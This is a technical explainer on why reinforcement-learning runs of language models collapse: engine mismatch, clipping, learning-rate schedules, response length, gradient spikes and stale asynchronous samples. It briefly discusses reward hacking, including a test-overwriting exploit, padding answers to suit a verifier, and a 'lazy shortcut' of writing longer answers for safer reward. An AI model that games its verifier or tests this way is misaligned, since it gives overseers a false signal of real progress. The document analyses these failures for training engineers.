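The average of $1/w$ over tokens from the training engine is exactly 1, because multiplying $\pi^{\text{samp}}/\pi^{\text{train}}$ by $\pi^{\text{train}}$ and summing over all tokens gives the sum of the sampling engine's probabilities. The difference between the actual and intended objectives is therefore a covariance:

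$$\Delta J=J'-J\approx\sum_{i,t}\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{train}}\!\Big(X_{i,t},\ \frac{1}{w_{i,t}}\Big)$$

Suppose a position has two possible tokens. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.5, and the sampling engine gives them 0.55 and 0.45. If $X$ is +1 for the first token and −1 for the second, the intended objective is 0, but the average over sampled text is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. This equals the covariance, and none of it comes from the verifier.

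In rollouts with a positive advantage, the extra term strengthens the push towards tokens that have a higher probability in the sampling engine than in the training engine, and weakens the push towards tokens with a lower probability there. In rollouts with a negative advantage, it does the reverse.

The formula is approximate because each rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group, and the weight $w$ accounts for only the current token, not the text before it. The formula also doesn't prove that mismatch must grow. The weights $w$ come from the old model and are constants in the gradient, so no single update directly optimizes for a larger mismatch. The claim that repeated updates increase it is based on experiments.

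### Testing the explanation

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition math, with 128 problems and 16 rollouts per step and four updates on each batch. They defined mismatch as the standard deviation of $w$ over all tokens in a step, which would be zero if the engines agreed.

The first experiment added truncated importance sampling to ordinary GRPO. This multiplies each token's loss by $w$, which cancels the $1/w$ in the objective up to the cap, but it leaves the arithmetic in both engines unchanged. The mismatch grew much more slowly, and validation accuracy improved. If the growth had come only from the software, changing the loss should not have affected it. Some growth remained, so the bias from sampling is not the only source.

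They then looked at clipping, which also changes the weights on individual tokens, because a clipped token gets no gradient. They kept the lower clipping range at 0.2 and set the upper one to 0.28, 0.24 or 0.2, where a smaller value clips more tokens. The mismatch grew faster with stronger clipping, even though by step 400 the weakest setting clipped only about 0.13% of tokens and the strongest 0.35%. GSPO clipped about 9% to 15% of whole rollouts, and its mismatch did not show this growth. Clipping a whole rollout changes the weights on all of its tokens equally.

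These comparisons are correlations across a handful of runs, and clipping also changes how far the model moves at each step. To test causation, Dong and colleagues took the stable GSPO set-up and deliberately distorted the token weights. They multiplied the contribution of every token with a probability below 0.1 by a constant $\delta$:

| Change to the GSPO objective | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| None | No abnormal growth |
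| Low-probability tokens weighted 1.2, 2 or 3 times as much | Grew, and faster with larger weights |
| Low-probability tokens weighted zero | Grew |
| Random weight on every token, mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 | No abnormal growth |

The random weights are the key control. They distorted individual tokens about as much as the smallest constant did, but they favoured no kind of token, so their effects averaged out. Performance in the runs with larger weights fell and did not recover. Dong and colleagues also tracked an approximation of the extra term in the objective. It rose during the run with $\delta=2$ but showed no such rise in the undistorted run.

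Part of the growth in mismatch could have a simpler explanation. Extra weight on unlikely tokens could make the model's output more random, and because engines disagree most about unlikely tokens, mismatch would then rise without any feedback through the objective. Entropy did surge in some of these runs, but mismatch also grew in the GRPO runs, where entropy fell, and when low-probability tokens had no weight. The injection experiments therefore show that a biased token weight can cause mismatch to grow, but not how much of the growth in an ordinary run it causes.

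Dong and colleagues think the process reinforces itself. Sampled tokens tend to have a higher probability in the sampling engine, and for unlikely tokens the average $w$ fell further below 1 as training went on. This distorts the weights more, which they think increases the mismatch again. They report that returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data did not prevent the collapse.

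Dense models have the same extra term in their objective, but the mismatch has much less room to grow. Over the same range of steps, Dong and colleagues saw the mismatch rise from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the mixture-of-experts model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained on a different set of problems. Expert switching is a likely reason for the difference, although they did not run the experiment with routing replay.

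All of these runs used A100 chips, so the effect may be weaker on newer hardware. Dong and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover every cause of collapse.

### How far the comparison with reward hacking goes

The name "objective-level hacking" is a deliberate analogy to reward hacking, in which a flaw in the verifier gives the optimiser a false signal. Here the false signal comes from distorted token weights. In both cases the signal has to be consistent. Random weights had no lasting effect, and the test-overwriting exploit spread because it worked on every problem.

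The results look quite different, though. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the verifier only checked math answers, and no behaviour earned reward without a correct answer. In the earlier formula $\bar R=s+e$, the exploited share $e$ therefore stays at zero while the solved share $s$ falls, so the reward drops instead of rising. The paper's summary for non-specialists on the website of the machine learning conference ICML describes models that lose reasoning ability late in training and, in severe cases, general language ability.

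The optimiser "hacks" the objective inside the trainer, which, like any policy-gradient loss, does not track the reward. The rollouts would therefore show worse answers but no exploit, and fixing the verifier would not help. An engineer who sees the word "hacking" could waste days looking for a loophole. This mechanism is also a poor explanation for a sudden jump in reward, because the documented effect is a decline.

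Mismatch provides a useful early warning of collapse. Dong and colleagues compared the early stages of their runs and found that mismatch rose noticeably while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal. Those two measures became abnormal later, when the model collapsed. Even then, entropy was ambiguous, since it fell in some failing runs and surged in others.

### A single bad token

Large disagreements can also occur without expert routing. *LongCat-Next* (2026), Meituan's report on a model for text, images and audio, describes a collapse during training on questions about images. The full model is a mixture of experts, but the report's reinforcement learning results come from a version built on Qwen-7B, a dense language model. If the collapse occurred in that version, expert switching cannot have caused it.

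The problem often came from a few tokens in a rollout, or even one. The sampling engine gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the training engine gave it as little as 0.01. The average difference for the other tokens in the same rollout was about 0.001. According to the Meituan team, these tokens are noise that the model would hardly ever sample if the arithmetic were right. Once one is sampled, the model continues from it, so the text that follows is unreliable too.

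Training can then reinforce the noise. As the garbled rollouts became more common, entropy and the gap between the engines rose, gradient norms surged and the reward fell. The effect was worst in long rollouts. The team calls this an entropy explosion.

Truncated importance sampling and a related method, which the report calls multiple importance sampling, delayed the explosion by only a few training steps, possibly because they barely correct the garbled text that follows a bad token. A token with probability 0.4 in the sampling engine and 0.01 in the training engine gets a weight of 0.025, which removes nearly all of its contribution. The text after it can still have weights close to 1, because both engines may assign similar probabilities to the continuation.

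The team also warns against judging a rollout by its average ratio. In a rollout of 2,000 tokens, this token changes the average log-probability gap by only 0.0018, which is easy to miss among ordinary rounding errors. It would show up in a score that adds up the gaps. The token would contribute about 2.7 to the summed $K_3$ score from the VeXact experiments, far above the threshold of 0.001.

The team's solution was to discard whole rollouts, with two filters:

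$$H_{\text{seq}}\le\mu_H+n\sigma_H,\qquad \max_t\big|\pi^{\text{samp}}(y_t)-\pi^{\text{train}}(y_t)\big|\le\delta_{\max}$$

The first condition removes a rollout from the update if its entropy $H_{\text{seq}}$ is unusually high relative to the mean $\mu_H$ and standard deviation $\sigma_H$ of its mini-batch. The second removes a rollout if the engines' probabilities differ by more than a threshold $\delta_{\max}$ at any token.

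The Meituan team reports that this strict filtering kept the noisy text out of training. Reward rose steadily, and accuracy on MathVision, a set of math problems with images, increased from 49.3% before reinforcement learning to 53.5% after.

The second filter suits the failure that the team saw, but it measures the difference between probabilities, not their ratio. If a token has a probability of 0.01 in one engine and 0.0001 in the other, the probabilities differ by a factor of 100, but the token would pass unless the threshold were below 0.0099. Ma and colleagues counted tokens by ratio, which would flag that case. The entropy filter may discard successes along with noise, because a rollout can be unusually random when the model is trying something new.

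## Learning rate: a surge, a collapse and a warning from response length

Engineers can also stabilise a run by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. A rate that is slightly too high can ruin even ordinary training, where there is no reward. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes a transformer that stayed stable for 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ but collapsed at about step 2,644 when trained at 8 × 10⁻⁴.

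*Beyond Precision* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Its main claim is that the mismatch between engines grows as training goes wrong, and that smaller updates keep the mismatch small. The evidence includes two runs that differed only in learning rate, in which there was an abrupt collapse and an abrupt rise.

### A collapse at 10⁻⁶

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 math problems from the *DAPO* dataset. Each step made a single update using 64 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt of up to 8,192 tokens each. The trainer ignored prompts whose rollouts all passed or all failed. At the default learning rate of 10⁻⁶, validation accuracy climbed quickly and then collapsed around step 300. An earlier version of *Beyond Precision*, posted in December 2025, puts the drop at steps 350 to 400.

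The gap between the two engines widened sharply at about the same time. The researchers measured it as

$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\delta_{i,t}\Big|$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts, $T_i$ the length of rollout $i$, and $\delta_{i,t}$ the difference between the engines' log-probabilities at token $t$. The inner sum runs over the whole answer. $M$ therefore tends to grow when answers get longer, even if the engines agree as closely as before on each token.

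Of the importance sampling corrections tried, only token weights truncated at 2 prevented the collapse. Most of the others kept training going for longer but then collapsed more completely than the uncorrected run. Even the run with truncated weights lost accuracy on a third set of math problems late in training.

Overfitting seems unlikely to have caused the collapse, although the run was in its second pass through the data by then (one pass took 204 steps). With only a quarter of the problems, accuracy dropped later, at about step 500 on AIME 2024 and step 600 on AIME 2025, after ten or more passes. With 2.5% of the problems, the model still improved for 300 steps, or roughly 60 passes. If memorisation had caused the collapse, the runs with fewer problems should have collapsed sooner, because they repeated each problem more often.

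### A surge at 10⁻⁷

The researchers then lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ and kept everything else the same. The model did not collapse, and the gap between the engines was much smaller. The lower rate did more than slow training tenfold, because the new curve was not a stretched copy of the old one. It surged suddenly at around step 1,500, whereas the faster run had risen evenly until it collapsed.

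*Beyond Precision* gives no evidence on what this surge was. The researchers use it to argue that the two runs learned in different ways, but they don't compare rollouts from before and after it or repeat the run with another seed. The December version compares the two learning rates by their accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025. If the surge was in that accuracy, the gain extended to problems outside the training set, so neither memorising the training problems nor an exploit that worked only on them could explain it.

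The model may simply have learned to reason at greater length. In the run with the higher learning rate, answers became about three times as long near step 100, while accuracy was still rising. At a tenth of that rate, the same change might happen some time after step 1,000.

Rounding could also have delayed the gains, as in Gao and Gao's logic-puzzle run. The *Beyond Precision* runs used BF16 by default. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a weight needs ten times as many updates to change its rounded value as at 10⁻⁶. For a weight of 0.1, that is about 3,900 updates. The researchers tested neither explanation.

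The surge shows that a jump resembling reward hacking can appear when only the learning rate changes. Some such jumps could still be reward hacking, since the learning rate may also affect how soon a run finds a real exploit.

### Noise that grows while the signal should shrink

The researchers explain the collapse using the gradient norm. The true gradient should shrink as a model masters its training problems, because the model has less left to learn from them. In the run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the norm grew instead, even after they divided it by response length. They conclude that the updates had become mostly noise, meaning both the random error of a finite batch and the systematic error that mismatch adds.

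A standard inequality shows why a smaller learning rate would help. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $b$ the systematic error in the estimate, $V$ the variance of the random error and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in weight space, the expected change in the objective is at least

$$\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\,\langle g,b\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V+\|b\|^2\big)$$

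The first term is real progress and the last is the harm from noise. Progress shrinks roughly in proportion to $\eta$, but the harm shrinks with $\eta^2$. With $L=1$, $\|g\|^2=1$, $V=25$ and no systematic error, a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$ gives progress of 0.095 and harm of 0.125, so the update may make the model worse. At $\eta=0.01$, progress is 0.00995 and harm is only 0.00125, so the model should improve, although it takes about ten steps to make the same progress.

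The middle term differs in that, if the systematic error points against the true gradient, a lower learning rate slows damage and progress in the same proportion, so the balance between them doesn't improve. In the VeXact experiments, mismatch produced a systematic error of this general kind. The inequality also assumes plain gradient steps, while most trainers use Adam, which rescales them.

The signal may not shrink as assumed, because this trainer learned only from groups that contained both successes and failures, so every group it used still provided a learning signal. The researchers could have measured signal and noise directly by computing gradients from two independent batches at the same weights, since only the signal would be common to both. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), which studies how the learning rate and stale samples together produce a collapse,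 reports that the alignment between gradients rose near the drop in reward. If random noise had taken over, the alignment should have stayed low.

### Three times the length, nine times the bound

Around step 110 of the 4B run, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. In a run with Qwen3-8B-Base, the surge came around step 90. Both surges came before accuracy showed any sign of trouble, so the researchers propose response length as an early warning.

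Their argument that length itself is dangerous starts from a single token. Suppose that at any point in any text, the two engines' next-token distributions differ by at most $\Delta_{\max}$ in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Each token adds a little to the difference between the texts the engines would produce, so after $t$ tokens the distributions over possible texts can differ by up to $2t\Delta_{\max}$. Adding these differences over all $T$ tokens of an answer gives a total that grows with $T^2$:

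$$\big\|\nabla J_{\text{actual}}-\nabla J\big\|\le 2B\,\Delta_{\max}\,T^2$$

Here $\nabla J$ is the gradient for text from the training engine, $\nabla J_{\text{actual}}$ is the gradient for text from the inference engine, and $B$ is the largest gradient that any token's log-probability can have. The bound becomes nine times as large if $T$ rises from 1,000 to 3,000, and sixteen times as large if it rises from 1,000 to 4,000.

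This is an upper bound on the error, and the researchers didn't measure whether the error itself grew ninefold. The bound is also loose. With rewards of 0 and 1, neither gradient can be longer than $BT$, so they differ by at most $2BT$. The quadratic bound is tighter than that only if $\Delta_{\max}$ is below $1/T$, or about 0.0003 for a 3,000-token answer. Worst-case disagreements can be far larger, as in Meituan's collapsing run. Many trainers average the loss over tokens, which divides the gradient by the length and would make the bound only three times as large when answers triple in length.

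The bound doesn't explain the timing either. Answers tripled in length around step 110, but accuracy didn't collapse until around step 300. The researchers hypothesize that the extra error gradually moves the weights into a region where small numerical differences have larger effects, perhaps because the objective curves more sharply there.

### Halving the learning rate after the surge

The proposed schedule keeps the initial learning rate for a fixed number of steps, called the decay period, and then halves it once per period until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. With a period of 204 steps, the rate is 10⁻⁶ up to step 204, 5 × 10⁻⁷ up to step 408, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ up to step 612, 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ up to step 816 and 10⁻⁷ from then on. The researchers recommend a period of about 1.8 times the step at which response length surges. The algorithm doesn't monitor response length, so an engineer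 has to find the surge and set the period.

They tried three periods on each model:

| Model | Decay period | Multiple of surge step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, surge near step 110 | 125 | 1.1 | Stable, slightly lower accuracy |
| | 204 | 1.9 | Stable, best accuracy |
| | 250 | 2.3 | Collapsed, but later |
| 8B, surge near step 90 | 100 | 1.1 | Little loss of accuracy |
| | 160 | 1.8 | Best accuracy |
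| | 204 | 2.3 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

On both models, the best setting kept the gradient norm steady and the gap between the engines small, and it reached a higher peak accuracy than a constant learning rate. The schedule also prevented the crash in a run with masked importance sampling, which discards any token whose weight exceeds 2 and had only slightly delayed the crash by itself. Adding the schedule to truncated importance sampling improved accuracy further. The December version reports that the schedule also worked in a multi-turn run with Qwen3-8B, using 128 prompts per step and a much shorter period of 50 steps.

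The failure at 250 steps suggests that the timing matters. The first halving came before the collapse but didn't prevent it, so the run may already have been unable to recover. A period of 204 steps was one pass through the data for both models, but it worked on the 4B model and not on the 8B one. This supports the researchers' view that the number of passes is a poor guide to when to cut the learning rate.

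The evidence that response length is the right guide is thinner. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family, trained on the same math dataset, and the paper doesn't report how many seeds it used. The experiments varied the step at which the learning rate fell, and both models could have become unstable at similar times for reasons unrelated to length. The researchers did not test whether holding answers at 1,000 tokens would have prevented the collapse.

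It is also unclear how much the mismatch contributed to the collapse, because a smaller learning rate does more than reduce mismatch. In the VeXact comparison, removing the mismatch kept the runs stable at an unchanged learning rate. Together, the two studies suggest that these collapses require both a numerical mismatch and updates large enough to worsen it, but no experiment in *Beyond Precision* removes the mismatch while keeping the learning rate at 10⁻⁶.

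### Other reasons for longer answers

Longer answers often accompany real learning. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), models learned to solve logic problems that needed longer and longer proofs. Their answers tended to grow during training, especially on the deeper problems, and validation accuracy eventually reached 90% at every depth they trained on. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a run, considered healthy, in which answers grew, became shorter for a while and then grew again before settling. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared policies with different length controls on math and coding tasks and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length.

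Responses can also grow longer when the model gains nothing by it, or when it is exploiting the verifier. If a verifier favours long answers, a model could learn to pad. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on training a trillion-parameter model, describes an answer format under which responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. A stricter format, which required the answer to end right after its closing tag, prevented the growth that came from trailing garbage. *Ring-Zero* also reports that answers kept getting longer on simple questions the model already answered correctly, and attributes this to a "lazy shortcut" in which more tokens are a safer route to reward.

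*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) gives reason to doubt that reward on those questions drives the growth. Prompts on which every rollout passes don't affect the update, yet the model's answers to them still grew longer, on both training and unseen problems. The model also used more words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin another round of checking. It must have learned this habit from other prompts and generalized it, so a surge in average length may reveal little about which problems the model is learning to solve.

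The choice of training problems can also affect response length. In one experiment in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a method for selecting prompts made response length rise sharply late in training. The paper links this to unsolvable problems, on which models often write almost to the length limit.

In some collapses, responses do not get longer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Their paper, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, reports that response length stayed nearly constant before the collapse while entropy rose sharply. When the reward penalises long answers, responses can get shorter instead. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes collapses in which length and accuracy suddenly fall together.

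### Spikes that cause a collapse and spikes that follow one

A slow rise in the gradient norm is different from a spike, which is a single norm far above its neighbours. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of small language models, flagged any update whose gradient norm exceeded five times the median of the previous 100. It found 4,089 such updates among 11.6 million, about one in 2,800, across 32 runs, all of which completed. These were supervised runs with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, here 1, without changing its direction. Spikes are therefore common in runs that never collapse, and the researchers warn against using the number of spikes to rank models by stability.

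In reinforcement learning, a spike can do more lasting damage, because an oversized update can also make the next batch of rollouts worse.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained partly on volunteers' computers, traced many of its loss and gradient spikes to the clipped objective, which doesn't limit the policy ratio when a token from a failed rollout has become more likely. Suppose the advantage is −1 and the current model is 100 times as likely to write the token as the old one. The unclipped product is −100 and the clipped one is −1.2, and the objective uses the smaller of the two, −100. The token's gradient is then 100 times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. *INTELLECT-2* capped the ratio at 4 for tokens with negative advantage, and training became much more stable. Since the cap acts directly on the extreme ratios, this is good evidence that the spikes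 were contributing to the collapses.

Ratios that large normally require several updates on the same batch. *INTELLECT-2* made eight updates per batch, but the runs in *Beyond Precision* made one, so a ratio of 100 there could only have come from a mismatch between the engines.

A wrong setting can cause a spike immediately. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes runs with the whole-rollout method GSPO that reused GRPO's clipping value of 0.2, when GSPO needs around 0.0003 to 0.0004. On the first step, the gradient norm reached about a million and the loss became an invalid number. A spike at step 1 can't result from a gradual decline, so it makes sense to check the configuration.

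In other runs the spike in gradient norm comes late. In one search run that Deng and colleagues studied, the reward rose and the gradient norm stayed steady between steps 60 and 120, but the probability the model gave its own correct answers was already falling. After about step 120 that probability dropped sharply and the gradient norm surged, with the reward starting to decline before the surge. This order makes sense because unlikely tokens have the largest gradients, and a model that has become unsure of its answers samples more of them.

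Deng and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a penalty whenever an update made a response with non-negative advantage less likely. Without the penalty, the run collapsed at around step 200. A weak penalty delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a stronger one prevented it. The gradient explosion may still have caused the final collapse in the runs that failed, but training had begun to go wrong earlier. In the VeXact experiments, too, the gradient norm of the run with recomputed probabilities spiked only after the reward had started to fall.

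A signal that reliably precedes a collapse may not be its cause. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that tokens in failed rollouts gave early warning of a collapse if the current model had become much less likely to write them. Removing those tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did, because the trainer was still making large updates on text that the current model would hardly ever reach.

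*INTELLECT-2* also reports a gradual increase in gradient norms that often preceded a collapse, mainly in larger models. Clipping gradients to a norm of 0.05 to 0.1 delayed the problem but did not eliminate it. In a separate test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward collapsed with `torch.compile`, which generates faster GPU kernels. The same run without it stayed stable for 1,200 steps. The suspected cause is a single faulty kernel, which changing the learning rate would not have fixed.

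## Stale samples: collapse in asynchronous training

A learning rate that is safe with fresh rollouts can be too high when the rollouts come from an older version of the model. Many systems train on old rollouts anyway, because waiting for fresh ones is slow. In a synchronous system, the trainer can't start an update until the slowest rollout in the batch has finished. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that some coding-agent episodes finish in minutes while others take hours or days. An asynchronous system keeps generating rollouts with the weights it has while the trainer updates the model. On six GPUs, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured 97 seconds per training step for a synchronous system and 26 for an asynchronous one.

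A sample's staleness is the number of weight updates since the model version that produced it. If the inference engine receives new weights every $S$ updates, where $S$ is the synchronisation interval, staleness repeatedly climbs from 0 to $S-1$ and resets, averaging $(S-1)/2$. For $S=32$ the average is 15.5 updates. How far the model moves in that time also depends on the learning rate.

### How old samples distort the update

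The policy ratio can correct for changes in the model since a sample was generated only if its denominator comes from the weights that generated the sample. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities with its current weights just before each batch, the ratio starts at 1 however old the rollouts are, so clipping can't account for their staleness.

Even with the right denominator, token-by-token ratios don't correct for the text before each token, just as with engine mismatch. If the old model made an early mistake that the current model would avoid, the later tokens can still have ratios near 1 and get nearly full weight.

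Group normalisation adds another error, because the pass rate in each group belongs to the old model. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* works out a simplified case with rewards of 0 and 1, whole-rollout ratios and no clipping. The average update on a prompt is then

$$C(q_{\text{old}})\,\nabla_\theta q_\theta,\qquad C(q)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\ \text{for large groups}$$

where $q_\theta$ is the current model's chance of passing and $q_{\text{old}}$ the chance for the model that wrote the rollouts. If the pass rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 since then, the multiplier is 3.33 when it should be 2.5, so the update is a third too large. If the rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, the multiplier is 2.5 when it should be 3.33, and the update does too little to bring the rate back up. On prompts that the model usually fails, stale statistics therefore amplify a movement that has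 already begun. On prompts that it usually passes, they dampen it.

The effect is weaker in small groups. In groups of 8, the exact formula makes the first update about 10% too large instead of a third too large, and in groups of 2 or 3 the effect vanishes. Clipping has the opposite effect because it removes the gradient from tokens whose probabilities have already moved far in the rewarded direction. The researchers therefore don't claim that the combined effect of the errors is always harmful.

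### Twelve settings on two models

To test when staleness causes collapse, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each step used 256 problems with 8 rollouts each. The trainer made one update per batch and had no protection against staleness apart from GRPO's usual clipping. The researchers combined three synchronisation intervals with four constant learning rates. The table gives the update at which each run collapsed, and the results were the same for both models.

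| Learning rate | $S=8$ | $S=16$ | $S=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with $S\eta$ of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed, where $S$ is the synchronisation interval and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Doubling the synchronisation interval therefore roughly halves the largest stable learning rate.

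The second pattern concerns the time of the collapse, which did not depend on $S$ in the recorded data:

$$t_{\text{collapse}}=\frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

For $S=32$ and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the product $S\eta$ is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the run should collapse. The formula predicts collapse at update 320, which is when it occurred. With $S=16$ at the same learning rate, the product is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the run was stable.

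A lower learning rate can therefore delay collapse without preventing it. At $S=32$, lowering the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 160. An engineer who checked the second run at update 100 would have seen no collapse and might have thought the problem was solved.

Early in training, the reward curve may not show the problem either. Unstable runs of the 3B model could improve at first, both in training reward and on 5,000 held-out problems, before losing those gains. *Stale but Stable* reports a similar case with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. When the inference engine received new weights after every step, the score on a competition benchmark stayed near 0.30. When it received them every 8 steps, the score was higher for a while, peaking near 0.34, but then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

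The Llama researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on competition math with $S=16$. At the three higher learning rates, reward rose quickly and then dropped abruptly, at updates 64, 128 and 320. These times again scale with $1/\eta$, but the constant is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the Llama value. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the model learned more gradually and was still stable after about 800 updates, although the formula predicts a collapse at 640. Because every Qwen run used the same $S$, these runs can't show whether the timing is independent of staleness.

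### Why the collapse might run on a clock

The researchers' explanation relies on Adam taking steps of nearly constant size at a given learning rate. If the updates keep pointing in the same direction, the distance the weights move is proportional to $t\eta$, the number of updates times the learning rate. The researchers assume that the GRPO objective is reliable only within some distance of the starting weights, and that the reward collapses when the model leaves that region. Under these assumptions, a model whose updates all point in the same direction leaves the region at a fixed value of $t\eta$.

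The updates keep pointing in one direction only if stale data reinforce the movement enough to outweigh the noise in the gradient. The strength of that feedback depends on the average staleness times the learning rate, $S\eta$, so this product would separate stable runs from unstable ones. Below the threshold, the updates largely cancel and the model may stay inside the region for much longer.

This fits the two patterns, but the experiments didn't measure how far the weights moved or whether the updates kept their direction. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) provide some independent support in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on rollouts from a sampling engine that kept its original weights. Runs at two learning rates followed the same curve when plotted against $t\eta$. The extra movement caused by stale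 data grew faster than linearly in $t\eta$, as expected if each error enlarges the next. These runs used plain gradient steps instead of Adam, so they support the feedback but not the constant speed.

### How precise the two patterns are

The agreement in the table is only approximate, because the recorded collapse times are always multiples of $S$. The inference engine received new weights every $S$ updates, and the researchers dated each collapse by the first set of updated weights whose rollouts showed the drop in reward. At $S=32$ and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the drop appeared in the rollouts after the first synchronisation, so the model could have failed at any point in updates 1 to 32. The recorded time would be the same even if it had failed four times sooner than the run with $S=8$.

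The row for 5 × 10⁻⁷ is a better test. With $S=8$, the run failed between updates 56 and 64. With $S=32$, the rollouts were still good at update 32 but not at update 64. The second run therefore lasted at least half as long as the first, which rules out a collapse time inversely proportional to $S$ but not a weaker effect. If the Llama runs all share one constant, it could be anywhere between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

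The stability boundary is also approximate, because the grid has no settings with $S\eta$ between 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. To narrow the gap, the researchers trained the 3B model at $S=32$ with learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸. All four runs stayed stable for about 1,400 updates, more than twice the collapse time the formula would have predicted. At $S=32$, the boundary lies between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

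For the 3B model, the largest stable learning rate is thus between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ at $S=8$, and between 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ at $S=32$. It fell by a factor of between 2 and 6.25 as $S$ quadrupled. Exact inverse proportion would give a factor of 4, so the data are consistent with the rule, but also with a noticeably weaker or stronger dependence on $S$.

Most settings had a single seed. The researchers repeated only the runs of the 3B model at $S=32$, with three seeds:

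| Learning rate | Result with each of the three seeds |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapse recorded at update 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse recorded at update 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse recorded at update 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Collapse recorded at update 320 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸ | Stable for 500 updates |

The average rewards before each collapse agreed to within 0.02. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, all three seeds had the same partial drop one batch before the full collapse. At 10⁻⁷, the collapse times differed by less than 32 updates in 320, or about 10%. At 10⁻⁶, the agreement is weak evidence, because any failure in the first 32 updates would have been recorded at the same update. The repeats of the stable runs are also weaker evidence at the two lowest learning rates, where the formula predicts a collapse only after update 500.

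Other systems don't share these constants. The run in *Stale but Stable* that sent weights every 8 steps had a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so $S\eta$ was 8 × 10⁻⁶, well above the Llama boundary. With plain GRPO it collapsed, but only at around step 429. If each step was one update, the Qwen3-8B constant predicts collapse at update 64.

Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B at the same learning rate and admitted rollouts up to 8 updates old. They report slower learning over the first 400 steps, but no collapse. Their system copied the weights to the inference engine after every update and used much smaller batches, and either difference could have affected the result. An engineer can therefore use the two formulas to adjust a set-up that has already collapsed a few times, but not to predict whether a new set-up will collapse.

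### A warning that comes late

The explanation depends on updates that keep pointing in the same direction from step to step, so the researchers also tracked the cosine between the gradients of consecutive steps. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In stable runs, the cosine sometimes rose at first while the reward climbed, then settled near zero. In the fast collapses, at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and above, it stayed elevated for much of the run. Near the stability boundary, the cosine was a poor guide to whether a run would collapse. At $S=32$ and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, it fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse. This happened with all three seeds, and also with Qwen3-8B at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

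Weights can move steadily even when the cosine is low, because the weights with the noisiest gradients dominate the cosine, while Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* gives a hypothetical example in which a few weights account for a millionth of the gradient noise, but their signal is ten times their own noise. If the other weights have no signal, the cosine is about 0.0001, yet Adam moves those few weights in a consistent direction at almost full speed. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't prove that a run is safe.

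### Clipping the stalest tokens harder

One way to make stale data less dangerous is to reduce their influence on the update. *Stale but Stable* proposes staleness-adaptive trust regions, which narrow GRPO's clipping range for the tokens whose probabilities have changed most since sampling. For each batch, the method finds the threshold $h$ that 90% of the log-ratios fall within. For a token with a larger log-ratio $d$, it multiplies the clipping parameter by

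$$\frac{1}{1+(d/h)^2}$$

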